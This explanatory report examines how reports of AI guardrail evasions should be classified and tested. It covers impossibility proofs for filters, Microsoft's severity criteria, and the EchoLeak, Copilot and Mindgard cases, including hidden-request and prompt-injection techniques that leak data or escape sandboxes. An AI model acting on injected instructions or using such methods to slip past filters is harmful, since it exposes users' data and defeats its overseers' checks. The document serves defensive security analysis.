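Ball and colleagues start with a program that generates varied, harmless prompts. Like a chatbot, it uses random numbers to choose its words. In their proof, an attacker replaces those numbers with an encrypted harmful request, and the decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. Well-encrypted data looks random, so the resulting prompts look like harmless ones. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can't run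 for the t steps needed to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.

The theorem is about a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof, and they concede that the model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any chatbot on the market decodes hidden requests like this. But they add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money). That is a good reason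 to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how many contrived weaknesses stayed theoretical.

Ball and colleagues proved that if the model and the attacker share a secret, even a filter with far more computing time than the model can fail. They proved a similar limit for filters that check outputs, but that proof defines harm by the verdict of an imagined judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They compare the judge to nature, because some harms may become apparent only when someone acts on the answer.

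For ordinary guardrails, the useful idea is the difference in computing power between the guardrail and the model. If a guardrail misjudges a text because it is too small, more training examples may not fully fix the problem. The proof would not cover a filter that had as much computing power as the model or could inspect the model's internal workings. An owner who cites Ball and colleagues to excuse a miss is relying on a limit that comes partly from their own decision to use a small external filter.

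### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) criticises earlier proofs, including the one by Glukhov and colleagues, for depending on strong assumptions. He assumes only that AI systems work by computation. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules, if it is powerful enough to describe arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument has five steps:

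1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because someone can always lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it must therefore be true that "every program that prints x is longer than n".
3. Suppose a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm this statement for some x. Someone could then write a search program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof, and prints the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
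4. The search program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount of code. If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n.
5. The search program is then a short program that prints x, although the checker has just confirmed that no short program does so. To avoid this contradiction, the checker must never confirm any statement of this kind, even though infinitely many of them are true.

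The five steps of Vassilev's proof show that a checker can't prove certain facts about how long a program must be to print a prompt. They don't show whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would let it through, so they don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof.

Suppose an owner blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb" and allows all others. A text search enforces this policy without error. All five steps still hold, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts and the same facts about program length remain unprovable. The theorem is therefore true of a policy that no prompt can evade. The policy would be a bad one, since people could ask about bombs in other words, but that problem comes from the difference between what the owner wrote and what the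 owner wanted.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. This version has an additional problem if the checker is a neural network. The search program has to include the checker, and a neural classifier can be hundreds of megabytes. A prompt of a million tokens is only about four megabytes, by Vassilev's figure of four characters per token. A program can always print a prompt by storing a copy of it, so the statement in step 2 can be true only if n is no larger than roughly the length of the prompt. The search program would then be longer than n, so the contradiction in step 5 would not arise.

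### Whether the Gödel argument applies to classifiers

Gödel's theorem is about systems that prove statements, and most guardrails don't prove anything. A classifier labels every prompt, because every score falls on one side of the threshold or the other. That label can be right or wrong whether or not anyone could prove the prompt harmful. Vassilev argues that his result covers every type of AI because they all compute. Limits on proof do apply to any program that checks proofs, but a classifier makes most of its errors because some hostile texts resemble harmless ones.

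The claim that every useful guardrail has some evasion is still plausible. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained gave overlapping scores to harmless and hostile texts, and attackers keep finding new evasions. But this evidence is empirical, and citing Gödel doesn't make the claim any more certain.

Nobody appears to have published a critique of Vassilev's proof. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), another impossibility paper, treats the comparison with Gödel more cautiously, calling it a "historical analogy" and stating that its own results don't follow from Gödel's.

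Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* objects more generally to proving something about an idealised system and then presenting it as a fact about real products. In its three examples, which don't include Vassilev, the papers' claims were more careful than the publicity about them. Vassilev's case is different because Help Net Security's sweeping headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, matches what he told NIST.

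### Existence, rate and cost

Even if the broad claim is true and every useful guardrail has at least one prompt that gets past it, this can't help anyone decide whether a particular guardrail is good enough. The claim would apply equally to a guardrail that misses half of all attacks and to one that takes a team of experts a year to defeat.

The counts given earlier from Anthropic's testing work out to about 19 high-risk evasions per million queries against its older system and about nine per million against the replacement. The second rate rests on only two evasions, too few to be sure of the improvement, but an owner would want to know about a difference of that size. The impossibility proofs can't show such a difference because they apply to both systems in the same way.

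Pérez-Acle states that his theorems don't give a probability of harm. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This should reassure an owner worried mainly about accidents, but it is less reassuring if the owner expects attackers, because they deliberately look for the rare cases.

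Ball and colleagues' proof is a partial exception because it covers both how much computation an attack takes and how often it succeeds. Their hypothetical attacker can produce harmful prompts with about as little computation as harmless ones, and a fast filter will pass both at nearly the same rate. However, these results hold only for the model they designed.

The proofs also don't show that a particular evasion is impossible to fix. Cohen's program P defeats detector D, but a different detector might recognise P, and D's owner could add P to a list of known viruses. Someone could then write a new program to defeat the updated detector, so the owner can fix each evasion that comes to light without ever having a detector that can't be evaded. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* describes a harder case, in which no program can detect a virus without error even when the defender has a sample.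 Such a virus has to take many forms, because a scanner can always detect a fixed file by listing it. An owner who claims that a reported evasion is unfixable needs evidence about that evasion, not just a general theorem.

Vassilev's practical aim, as he put it in NIST's June 2026 announcement, is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders still have room to make the search harder, for example by regularly updating the guardrail. He warned that this may be more difficult than it was for conventional software, where finding an unknown flaw often took the resources of a government. Ordinary language gives attackers many more ways to hide what they want.

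The cost of finding an evasion is a better basis for classifying it than the impossibility proof, because people can estimate that cost by testing the guardrail against an adaptive attacker. The guardrail's owner still has to decide which attackers to plan for, because a search that costs $50,000 would deter most hobbyists but not a criminal group that expects to make $1 million.

An evasion can also cost far more to find than to use. If a team spends $50,000 on a search and posts the result online, the next attacker pays almost nothing. Vassilev makes a similar point about conventional software, where a weakness found in one company's system is often soon exploited in others. An evasion that was expensive to find might reasonably count as an expected miss while only its finder knows it. Once it is public, the guardrail no longer meets Vassilev's criterion for that attack, and the owner has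 a much stronger reason to fix it.

The impossibility argument does not apply to failures where the owner promised something that a program can reliably do. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces Cohen's question with a form of risk assessment that a program can decide for a large class of behaviours. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) also advises redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and leave the cases in between undecided.

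An owner might promise, for example, that an agent will send email only to addresses on a fixed list. A program can check an address against the list quickly and without error. If an attacker gets the agent to send a file to another address, the owner can't attribute the failure to Cohen's or Gödel's proofs. Checking the address would have prevented it, even if no classifier can recognise every malicious email that might lead the agent to break the promise.

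## What the guardrail promised and what the evasion reached

Few guardrails come with a promise as clear as one that an agent will email only the addresses on a list, which anyone can check. Whoever handles a report of an evasion therefore has to find out what the guardrail was supposed to guarantee. This includes whether its owner sold it as a security boundary, whether customers relied on it as one, or whether everyone understood it to be one layer that would sometimes fail.

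The handler also needs to know what the attacker gained by getting past the guardrail. An email that fools a classifier does no harm if it goes unread, but it can expose a company's files if an agent acts on it. The handler can often answer both questions from the product's documentation and the report, before running any tests.

### How Microsoft decides which Windows flaws to fix

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, published since 2018, explain when a reported flaw gets a security update. Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it will only consider the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it can make exceptions.

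A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft names ten of them in Windows. One keeps a user from reading or changing another user's data without permission, and another keeps a sandboxed program (one run in a closed-off environment) away from everything outside the sandbox. By default, a component that Microsoft hasn't named is not a boundary. Microsoft's criteria also list some boundaries that people wrongly assume exist. For example, Windows has no boundary between an administrator and the main part of the system's core, because an administrator can already switch off its protections.

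Security features protect against more specific threats. Microsoft treats them in two ways, depending on whether it expects the feature to work every time.

| Type of protection | Example in Windows | Default response to a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separation between two users' data | Fix it if it is severe enough |
| Security feature meant to be robust | BitLocker, which encrypts a disk | Fix it if it is severe enough |
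| Defence-in-depth feature | User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes | Consider it for a later version |

Defence-in-depth features may be limited by design. Microsoft reasons that a bypass of such a feature "by itself does not pose a direct risk", because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or another technique, such as tricking the user.

Two features that do almost the same job can fall in different rows. AppLocker is meant to stop unauthorised applications from running, and Microsoft lists it as defence in depth. Windows Defender Application Control is meant to let only approved code run, and Microsoft intends to fix bypasses of it, with some stated exceptions. Knowing what a guardrail does is therefore not enough to classify an evasion. Two companies could run the same classifier and owe their customers different responses, because one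 offered it as an extra check and the other as the protection that keeps data safe.

Windows Hello is also among the features that Microsoft intends to fix, which fits with the CVE identifier that its recognition error received.

These criteria cover only Windows, and none of the listed features is an AI guardrail. They also let the supplier decide which protections count as boundaries, so a customer who relies on AppLocker as a boundary may find that nobody will fix a bypass. The claim that a bypass poses no direct risk holds only if another protection is still in place after the feature is bypassed. Windows usually has one, but a newly built AI agent may not.

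### How Microsoft rates flaws in AI systems

Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI in August 2023 to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing the impact of reports (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft now rates a prompt injection by its result. A flaw that lets the attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the attack needs at least one click.

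Microsoft's classification also has an entry closer to guardrail evasion, called input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that a model gives the wrong result. It has the same two severity ratings as prompt injection, and they depend on the same consequences. A misclassified input therefore has no fixed severity, and an engineer has to trace its effects.

Microsoft classes harmful answers separately, as in or out of scope for investigation, without a severity rating. Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons can be in scope if it is not readily available to the public. Staff consider how detailed the answer is, whether people could find the information elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. Getting an AI product to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, "is not considered to be a vulnerability".

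Under Microsoft's ratings, a prompt injection that exposes one person's emails can be Critical, while a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon has no severity. The ratings measure damage to the security of Microsoft's users, and the person who asked for the instructions has not lost anything. The difference does not necessarily mean that Microsoft thinks the emails matter more. But a handler who uses only a scale of this kind could overlook the worst kind of jailbreak.

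### Defences that guarantee and defences that reduce

Microsoft (2025) describes two kinds of defence against indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a source such as an email or web page. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system around it contains an unpredictable AI model. A probabilistic defence makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Microsoft describes its own guardrail, a classifier called Prompt Shields, as probabilistic.

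An ordinary classifier is probabilistic here in the sense that nobody can guarantee its answer on a text it has not seen. The word can be misleading because Microsoft attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the system, and a classifier's scores need not be random.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but says that detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically is an unsolved research problem. It therefore tries to design its products so that an injection that gets through does no damage. Access controls can limit which documents its AI assistant, Copilot, may use. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a way for injected text to leak data, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and then blocked related ones. Where neither detection nor blocking is good enough, it asks the user to approve the action. In Outlook, for example,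 Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends designing systems "with the expectation that some attacks will succeed".

A handler can use this distinction to interpret a single failure. If a rule meant to block all unapproved web addresses lets one through, someone made an error that an engineer can find. A single miss by a classifier is no evidence of such an error, but a miss rate far above the one its owner stated would be a reason to investigate.

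### Why a prompt has no boundary inside it

Security engineers have largely solved a similar-looking attack called SQL injection. Many websites store data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. The established remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database can't treat the text as a command, whatever it contains.

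David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have an equivalent remedy. A database handles commands and stored text differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A large language model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. Training can teach it to give the developer's instructions more weight, but the model has no built-in distinction between the two.

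David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. Engineers can normally repair such a program. He thinks they can't fully repair a language model, so its operators have to reduce how often it gets confused and how much damage it can then do. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

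He mainly recommends putting deterministic limits on what the system can do. One simple rule, taken from an online discussion, is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. A model could then not access private files while reading email from strangers. He is less hopeful about filters that look for known hostile phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase them, and he warns readers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

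This argument rests on how today's models work, and David C hedges it with phrases such as "a good chance". A future design might separate instructions from data. The argument is still more useful than the impossibility proofs for someone sorting reports, because it identifies where a boundary can exist. The owner can enforce one around the model, in the code that decides which files the model may open and which actions it may take, but a classifier that reads the prompt can't create one inside the model.

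David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, while Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. They would give a developer much the same advice, but a reporter who follows David C's usage and sends Microsoft an injection without showing any impact should expect a rejection.

### Finding out what was promised

The supplier's own descriptions of the guardrail are the most direct evidence of what it promised customers. A supplier that gives an error rate in its documentation, or tells developers there to add other safeguards, is presenting the guardrail as a layer. If its sales page says the product stops prompt injection, the supplier is presenting it as a boundary, even though no classifier can guarantee that. When the documentation and the sales page conflict, the handler should record both, since the customer may have bought the product because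 of the sales page.

The design of the application can contradict all of this. One test is to ask what an attacker could reach if the guardrail allowed every input. If access controls would still protect private data, the guardrail is a layer, but if a stranger could read the data, the developer has used the guardrail as a boundary, whatever the documentation calls it. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes the violation of an implicit security policy, and users of an email assistant can fairly assume that strangers can't read their mail.

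The supplier and the application developer are sometimes different companies that made different promises. The supplier may have offered a best-effort filter, while the developer may have told users that their data was safe. The same evasion can then be routine for the supplier and a serious failure for the developer, so a verdict should always state whose product it describes.

### EchoLeak

The second question, what the attacker gained, is easiest to answer when data can leave the product. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's emails and documents, and named the attack EchoLeak. According to Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, an attacker could send a harmless-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. Under certain conditions, Copilot would then leak a limited amount of internal data without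 the victim's knowledge.

Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability, released updates and recorded it as CVE-2025-32711. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers and was adding further defence-in-depth measures.

Microsoft points out that the attack could reach only data that the victim could already see. That limits the data at risk, but the person who sent the email had no right to see any of it. Users expect a product to enforce this sort of boundary, between an outsider and an employee's files, every time.

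Aim's researchers told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents, and compared it to the software flaws of the 1990s that let attackers take over people's devices. This fits David C's argument. If the researchers are right, teaching a classifier to recognise the EchoLeak email would fix very little, because an attacker could write a different one. Closing the route by which the data left would protect against both emails.

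### John Russell's four Copilot reports

The security engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot and made the disagreement public after Microsoft rejected them. According to TecnetOne, a security company, the reports covered direct and indirect prompt injections that revealed the system prompt, a way around Copilot's file type restrictions, and a way to run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses for code.

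Microsoft replied that the findings were out of scope under its published criteria, Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) reported in January. The company said a report can be out of scope because no security boundary was crossed, the effects stay within the finder's own environment, or the information revealed is of low privilege. This is consistent with its bounty rules, which require reports to demonstrate a qualifying security impact.

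Russell's best counter-argument is that Claude rejected inputs that Copilot accepted. He concluded that the fault lay in how Microsoft checks inputs, not in a limit shared by all language models. Some other researchers also saw the findings as poor input validation, an ordinary and fixable mistake.

The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those inputs, since a competitor's stricter check did. It is weaker evidence of a vulnerability, because it doesn't show that accepting the inputs let anyone reach something they shouldn't, and that lack of impact is Microsoft's main argument for closing the reports. The comparison also doesn't show that Claude would reject a reworded version.

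Each finding needs its own assessment, though, and a revealed system prompt is the easiest to judge. According to TecnetOne, the security non-profit OWASP considers revealing the prompt harmless in itself, but a risk if it contains sensitive data or if the product depends on it to enforce security rules. An attacker can also work out many of the rules by watching how the assistant responds. Putting a password in a system prompt is a mistake even before anyone extracts it.

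The commands ran inside an environment meant for running commands, so the relevant boundary is the one around that environment. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reported that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs showed that a single Word document could break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Russell's report, as described, contained no comparable escape.

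Microsoft has not always treated such findings the same way. Researchers at Eye Security gained root access, meaning full administrative control, inside Copilot's sandbox. They wrote that this got them "absolutely nothing", because they found no useful files and no way out. Microsoft nevertheless fixed the flaw and rated it a moderate vulnerability, possibly because the software was supposed to withhold root access, whereas Copilot is supposed to run ordinary commands. A reporter could still reasonably ask why Microsoft fixed the problem in one case but not another, when each affected only the finder's own session.

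The file-type restriction is harder to judge because the public accounts don't establish what Microsoft wanted it to prevent. A bypass weakens a real protection if the restriction exists to keep dangerous files away from code that might mishandle them, but it is closer to an ordinary product fault if the restriction exists because Copilot handles some formats badly. A complete fix may also be difficult, since Copilot has to accept text and people can represent almost any file as text.

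Findings that look harmless alone can also become steps in a larger attack. In August 2026 Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw that involved getting the assistant to talk about itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Closing a report for lack of impact is therefore reasonable only if the company will reopen it when someone shows an impact.

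### Mindgard's disclosures on standalone classifiers

Mindgard, an AI security company, published evasions of guardrails not tied to any particular product. *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) covers a free classifier that Meta offers developers for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks. *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2025) covers two similar classifiers from the security company Protect AI. In both cases, Mindgard says that an attacker could "fully evade, or greatly degrade" the classifiers' accuracy, and that the attacks would then reach whatever application the classifiers were protecting.

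The classifiers hold no emails, files or passwords, so an attacker who gets past one on a test computer gains nothing directly. Mindgard says that many guardrail systems use them, so the consequences depend on applications that neither Mindgard nor the suppliers control. One developer may use Prompt Guard to decide which messages to log, while another may use it as the only check before an agent acts on an email.

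Such evasions can still matter. A classifier's purpose is to tell hostile text from harmless text, and a method that defeats it on most attacks removes most of its value. Without an application, the handler can't yet say how serious the consequences are. The handler should first judge the report on how many attacks the method works for and how reliably, and each developer who uses the classifier should then judge it again.

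Fixing these classifiers is also harder than fixing Copilot, which Microsoft runs on its own servers. Developers can download a free model, and a retrained version doesn't protect them until they replace their copy. Mindgard told Meta about its findings on 11 March 2025 and published them two days later, but gave Protect AI 19 days. Two days is very little time to retrain a classifier and check the new version for false alarms, let alone for developers to install it.

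### Four verdicts

In these cases, "the guardrail was evaded" could describe a fault in the guardrail's code, an unsafe application, a classifier that failed badly without any fault in its code, or an ordinary error. We can tell these apart by using the two questions and the earlier distinction between discrepancies and judgement errors.

| Verdict | What went wrong | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
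| Software defect in the guardrail | The guardrail didn't run, ran too late or checked the wrong text | The engineers who built or connected it |
| Vulnerability of the application | A miss let an attacker reach data or actions that the application should have protected | The application's developer |
| Serious safeguard failure without a software defect | The classifier ran correctly but misjudged the text, and the consequences or the number of misses went well beyond what its owner had accepted | The guardrail's owner |
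| Expected miss | The classifier misjudged a text within its accepted error rate, and little or nothing followed | Nobody urgently, though the owner should keep the example |

*A software defect* can exist even if the classifier is excellent, so an engineer should check when the guardrail ran as well as replay the text that the model received. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, the output check that failed in an attack called SearchLeak took effect only after the user's browser had acted on Copilot's answer. That check was a fixed rule, but a classifier could have the same timing error, and retraining would not fix it. Such a defect counts as a vulnerability once it has a security impact, which it often will, because an attacker can usually trigger it on demand.

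*A vulnerability of the application* exists when the developer knew, or should have known, that the classifier would miss some attacks, and let a miss lead to harm anyway. This is true whether or not the guardrail performed badly. The usual remedy is to limit what the application can do after a miss. A better classifier would reduce the number of incidents, but a miss could still cause the same harm.

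*A serious safeguard failure* covers harm that has no obvious place in conventional vulnerability handling. Intigriti, the bug bounty company, draws a similar line for CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. CVSS works for an injection that gets a shop's chatbot to return another customer's order, because the injection exposes confidential data. It doesn't fit a chatbot producing harmful text, because the harm falls on people or on the company's reputation without any technical damage. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions is a serious safeguard failure, and so is a method that reliably defeats a detector on most attacks, even if nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

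*An expected miss* is the right verdict only if the owner has measured and accepted an error rate and can show that the evasion fits within it. The verdict no longer applies once many people start reusing the evasion.

One report can receive two verdicts, for example when a guardrail has a timing error and the application behind it also gives the model too much access. The handler should record both, because the engineers who correct the timing may work at a different company from the developers who need to restrict the access. It helps to check for a software defect before attributing the evasion to misclassification, because retraining the classifier makes little sense if it never received the text.

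### The verdicts on the three cases

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in the application, Copilot. Microsoft's account doesn't identify which check, if any, should have caught the email, but the classification doesn't depend on that. If a classifier had scored the email just below its threshold, the team that runs the classifier could treat it as an expected miss and add it to the next round of training. The team that runs Copilot would still need to fix the product, because an outsider could obtain an employee's data. Microsoft issued a CVE and an update and added extra layers of protection, which is consistent with this classification.

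On the public evidence, most of Russell's findings aren't vulnerabilities. Revealing a system prompt that holds no secrets and enforces nothing is an expected miss, as is an injection whose only effect is to reveal that prompt. Running commands in a sandbox built for that purpose isn't an evasion unless Microsoft meant to forbid those commands. The file-type bypass comes closest to a software defect, because the upload check and Copilot treated the same content differently. Microsoft should repair the check if it was intended as a protection, but the repair is a low priority because no impact has been demonstrated.

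Microsoft was therefore probably right not to classify these reports as vulnerabilities, but Russell was right that calling something a limitation of AI doesn't prove that nobody can improve it. Microsoft could have acknowledged both points by replying, "This check has a gap, but we found no security impact." Russell would then also have known what further evidence could change the decision.

The Mindgard disclosures show no application vulnerability, because they name no application that was harmed. If "fully evade" holds for most attacks, the best classification is a serious safeguard failure. An owner can't call it an expected miss when the detection rate shown to customers no longer holds against someone who knows the method. The failure could also come close to the CVE Program's exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". The classification would change to a software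 defect if the cause turned out to be a step that altered the text before the model scored it, since an engineer could correct that step. Each developer who uses one of these classifiers still has to work out what an attacker would reach after evading it.

### When the guardrail is the only protection

The hardest reports to classify concern products whose only safeguard is the guardrail. For example, an assistant might read incoming email and be able to open all of its user's files and send messages to anyone. A classifier checks each email for hostile instructions, and nothing else limits what the assistant does. If 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a year and the classifier catches 99% of them, about ten get through, and each could expose the user's files.

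The ten emails are expected misses for the classifier's supplier, which may have advertised exactly this performance. The assistant still has a vulnerability, because its developer used a 99% filter as a security boundary. Microsoft's argument that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk doesn't apply here, since the attacker has nothing else to defeat.

A company can reasonably accept a known risk to its own data if the people who made the decision understood the figures. Having knowingly accepted the risk is a much weaker defence for the developer when the files belong to customers who were told only that an AI filter protected them. Those customers bear the loss, and nobody asked them to accept a one in a hundred risk per attack.

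This verdict does mean that the product was vulnerable from the day it launched, before anyone had evaded the classifier. The evasion revealed the flaw but didn't cause it, so blocking the reported email doesn't fix it. The developer needs to restrict which files the assistant can open while it reads a stranger's email, restrict where it can send them, or make the user approve each message. Some of the ten emails would still get past the classifier, but that would no longer be enough to take the files.

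These restrictions make the assistant less useful, and some products can't work with them. If customers want an agent that answers strangers by looking things up in private files, the developer has no good solution. David C advises developers in that situation to consider not using a language model. A developer who goes ahead should at least describe the remaining risk to customers, so that they don't expect protection the guardrail can't provide.

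The reasoning is different for a chatbot that might give a user instructions for a weapon, because the answer itself is the harm. There are no files for an access control to protect, and no fixed rule can recognise every dangerous answer. If the classifier is the last protection and a jailbreak gets detailed instructions past it, the evasion is a serious safeguard failure, however low the classifier's overall miss rate. If the answer contains only what a public encyclopaedia offers, the same evasion is an expected miss.

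The developer of such a chatbot can also train the model itself to refuse such requests, limit sensitive subjects to users whose identity they have checked, and watch for accounts that keep trying. None of these measures gives a guarantee, but each can stop some of the attacks that the classifier misses. A developer who uses none of them has much less justification for calling any miss expected, because the classifier's accepted error rate is then also the rate at which people who seek dangerous answers get them.

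## How to test one guardrail against an adaptive attacker

One report isn't enough to tell whether an evasion falls within the owner's accepted error rate, because the reporter sends the attempt that got through and may not have counted the ones that failed. After a replay rules out a discrepancy, the handler still has to find out whether the reporter got lucky or has a method that works reliably for others.

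An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the guardrail works and designs attacks against it. The tester can play this role or write a program to do it. Five measurements matter: the attack's success rate per attempt, its chance of success over repeated attempts, the range of requests it works for, the resources needed to find it, and the guardrail's false positive rate at the same threshold.

### Success rate per attempt

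A tester can write new attacks by the same method as the reported one, perhaps 200 of them, and count how many get through. This is more informative than resending the reported text, which will normally get the same score. If four of the 200 get through, the success rate is 2%, though a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 5%.

The tester also needs to send the same requests without the method. If 2% get through either way, the method adds nothing, and the reporter has probably just seen the guardrail's ordinary errors. If plain requests almost never get through but 80% do with the method, the guardrail has a weakness that anyone who learns the method can use.

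The tester should record separately how often attacks pass the guardrail and how often they produce a harmful result, because the target model may still refuse, or the text may be too garbled for it to follow.

Judging harmful results in bulk usually takes another AI model, which can also make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models' safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI, checked its automated graders against human judgements of 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. When successes are rare, the wrongly counted failures matter more. If 1% of attacks worked, graders with these error rates would report about 3%, so a person should check the reported successes before anyone acts on them.

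### Success over repeated attempts

The earlier example of an attacker who tries 100 variants is one case of a general formula. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2% per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
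| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A guardrail that stops 98% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 50 times. The number of attempts a product allows therefore determines whether a method that works 2% of the time is a rare miss or a dependable way through. Anyone with a free copy of a classifier can try thousands of variants in private, while the user of a hosted service may lose their account after a few dozen. Someone who plants hostile text in a web page may not find out which attempts worked. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, notes that an attacker who sees only the system's ordinary answers gets no clear signal of success.

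The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a method always works for 2% of requests and never for the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but an attacker could try one of the other requests 50 times and never get an answer. The tester can check for this by trying the same request repeatedly. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, since an attacker who learns from failures may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

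### When every attempt fails

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

Finding no successful attacks in a small test is weak evidence that a guardrail is secure. *Composable Trust for Language Models* reports that none of 12 adaptive attempts got the system to authorise an action it should have refused. Twelve failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. The paper also offers a proof that such attempts can't succeed, and its security claim depends almost entirely on that proof.

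*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in a much larger test of 15,000 attacks. The defense was a filter, written in ordinary application code, that checked the model's answers before users saw them. The rule of three would put its leak rate below 0.02%.

That bound covers only attacks like those in the test. A thousand failed prompts in English are no evidence about prompts in other languages. Automated attackers also build each attempt on earlier ones, so 15,000 attempts by one program may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent attempts. A rate below 0.3% can still be too high. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

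### Breadth across requests

A method that gets one question answered may depend on something specific to that question, so testers try it on many requests from the same domain. They call it a universal jailbreak if it works on most of them, but they disagree about what "most" means and what to count.

Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of a domain's 72 test requests. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues required success on at least six of eight questions, which is also 75%. The shorter test is much easier to pass by luck. A method that worked half the time, independently for each question, would have about a 14% chance of succeeding on at least six of eight questions, but almost no chance of succeeding on at least 54 of 72.

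In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading companies' models, Davies calls a jailbreak universal if it lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. This definition sets no percentage. It is closer to how someone would misuse a model, because building a weapon takes many connected steps, and a jailbreak that gets answers to 80% of separate questions may still miss the step on which the whole project depends. But two testers could easily disagree about whether a process was complete, while they would have no trouble agreeing on whether a count reached 54. A report that calls a jailbreak universal should therefore say which definition it uses and how many requests the tester tried.

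Prompt injection needs a different breadth test because the attacker chooses the hostile instruction but usually not the user's task or the other text the agent reads. A dependable injection has to work across many tasks and texts, and one that works only when the user asks a particular question is closer to a rare miss by the guardrail.

### Cost to find

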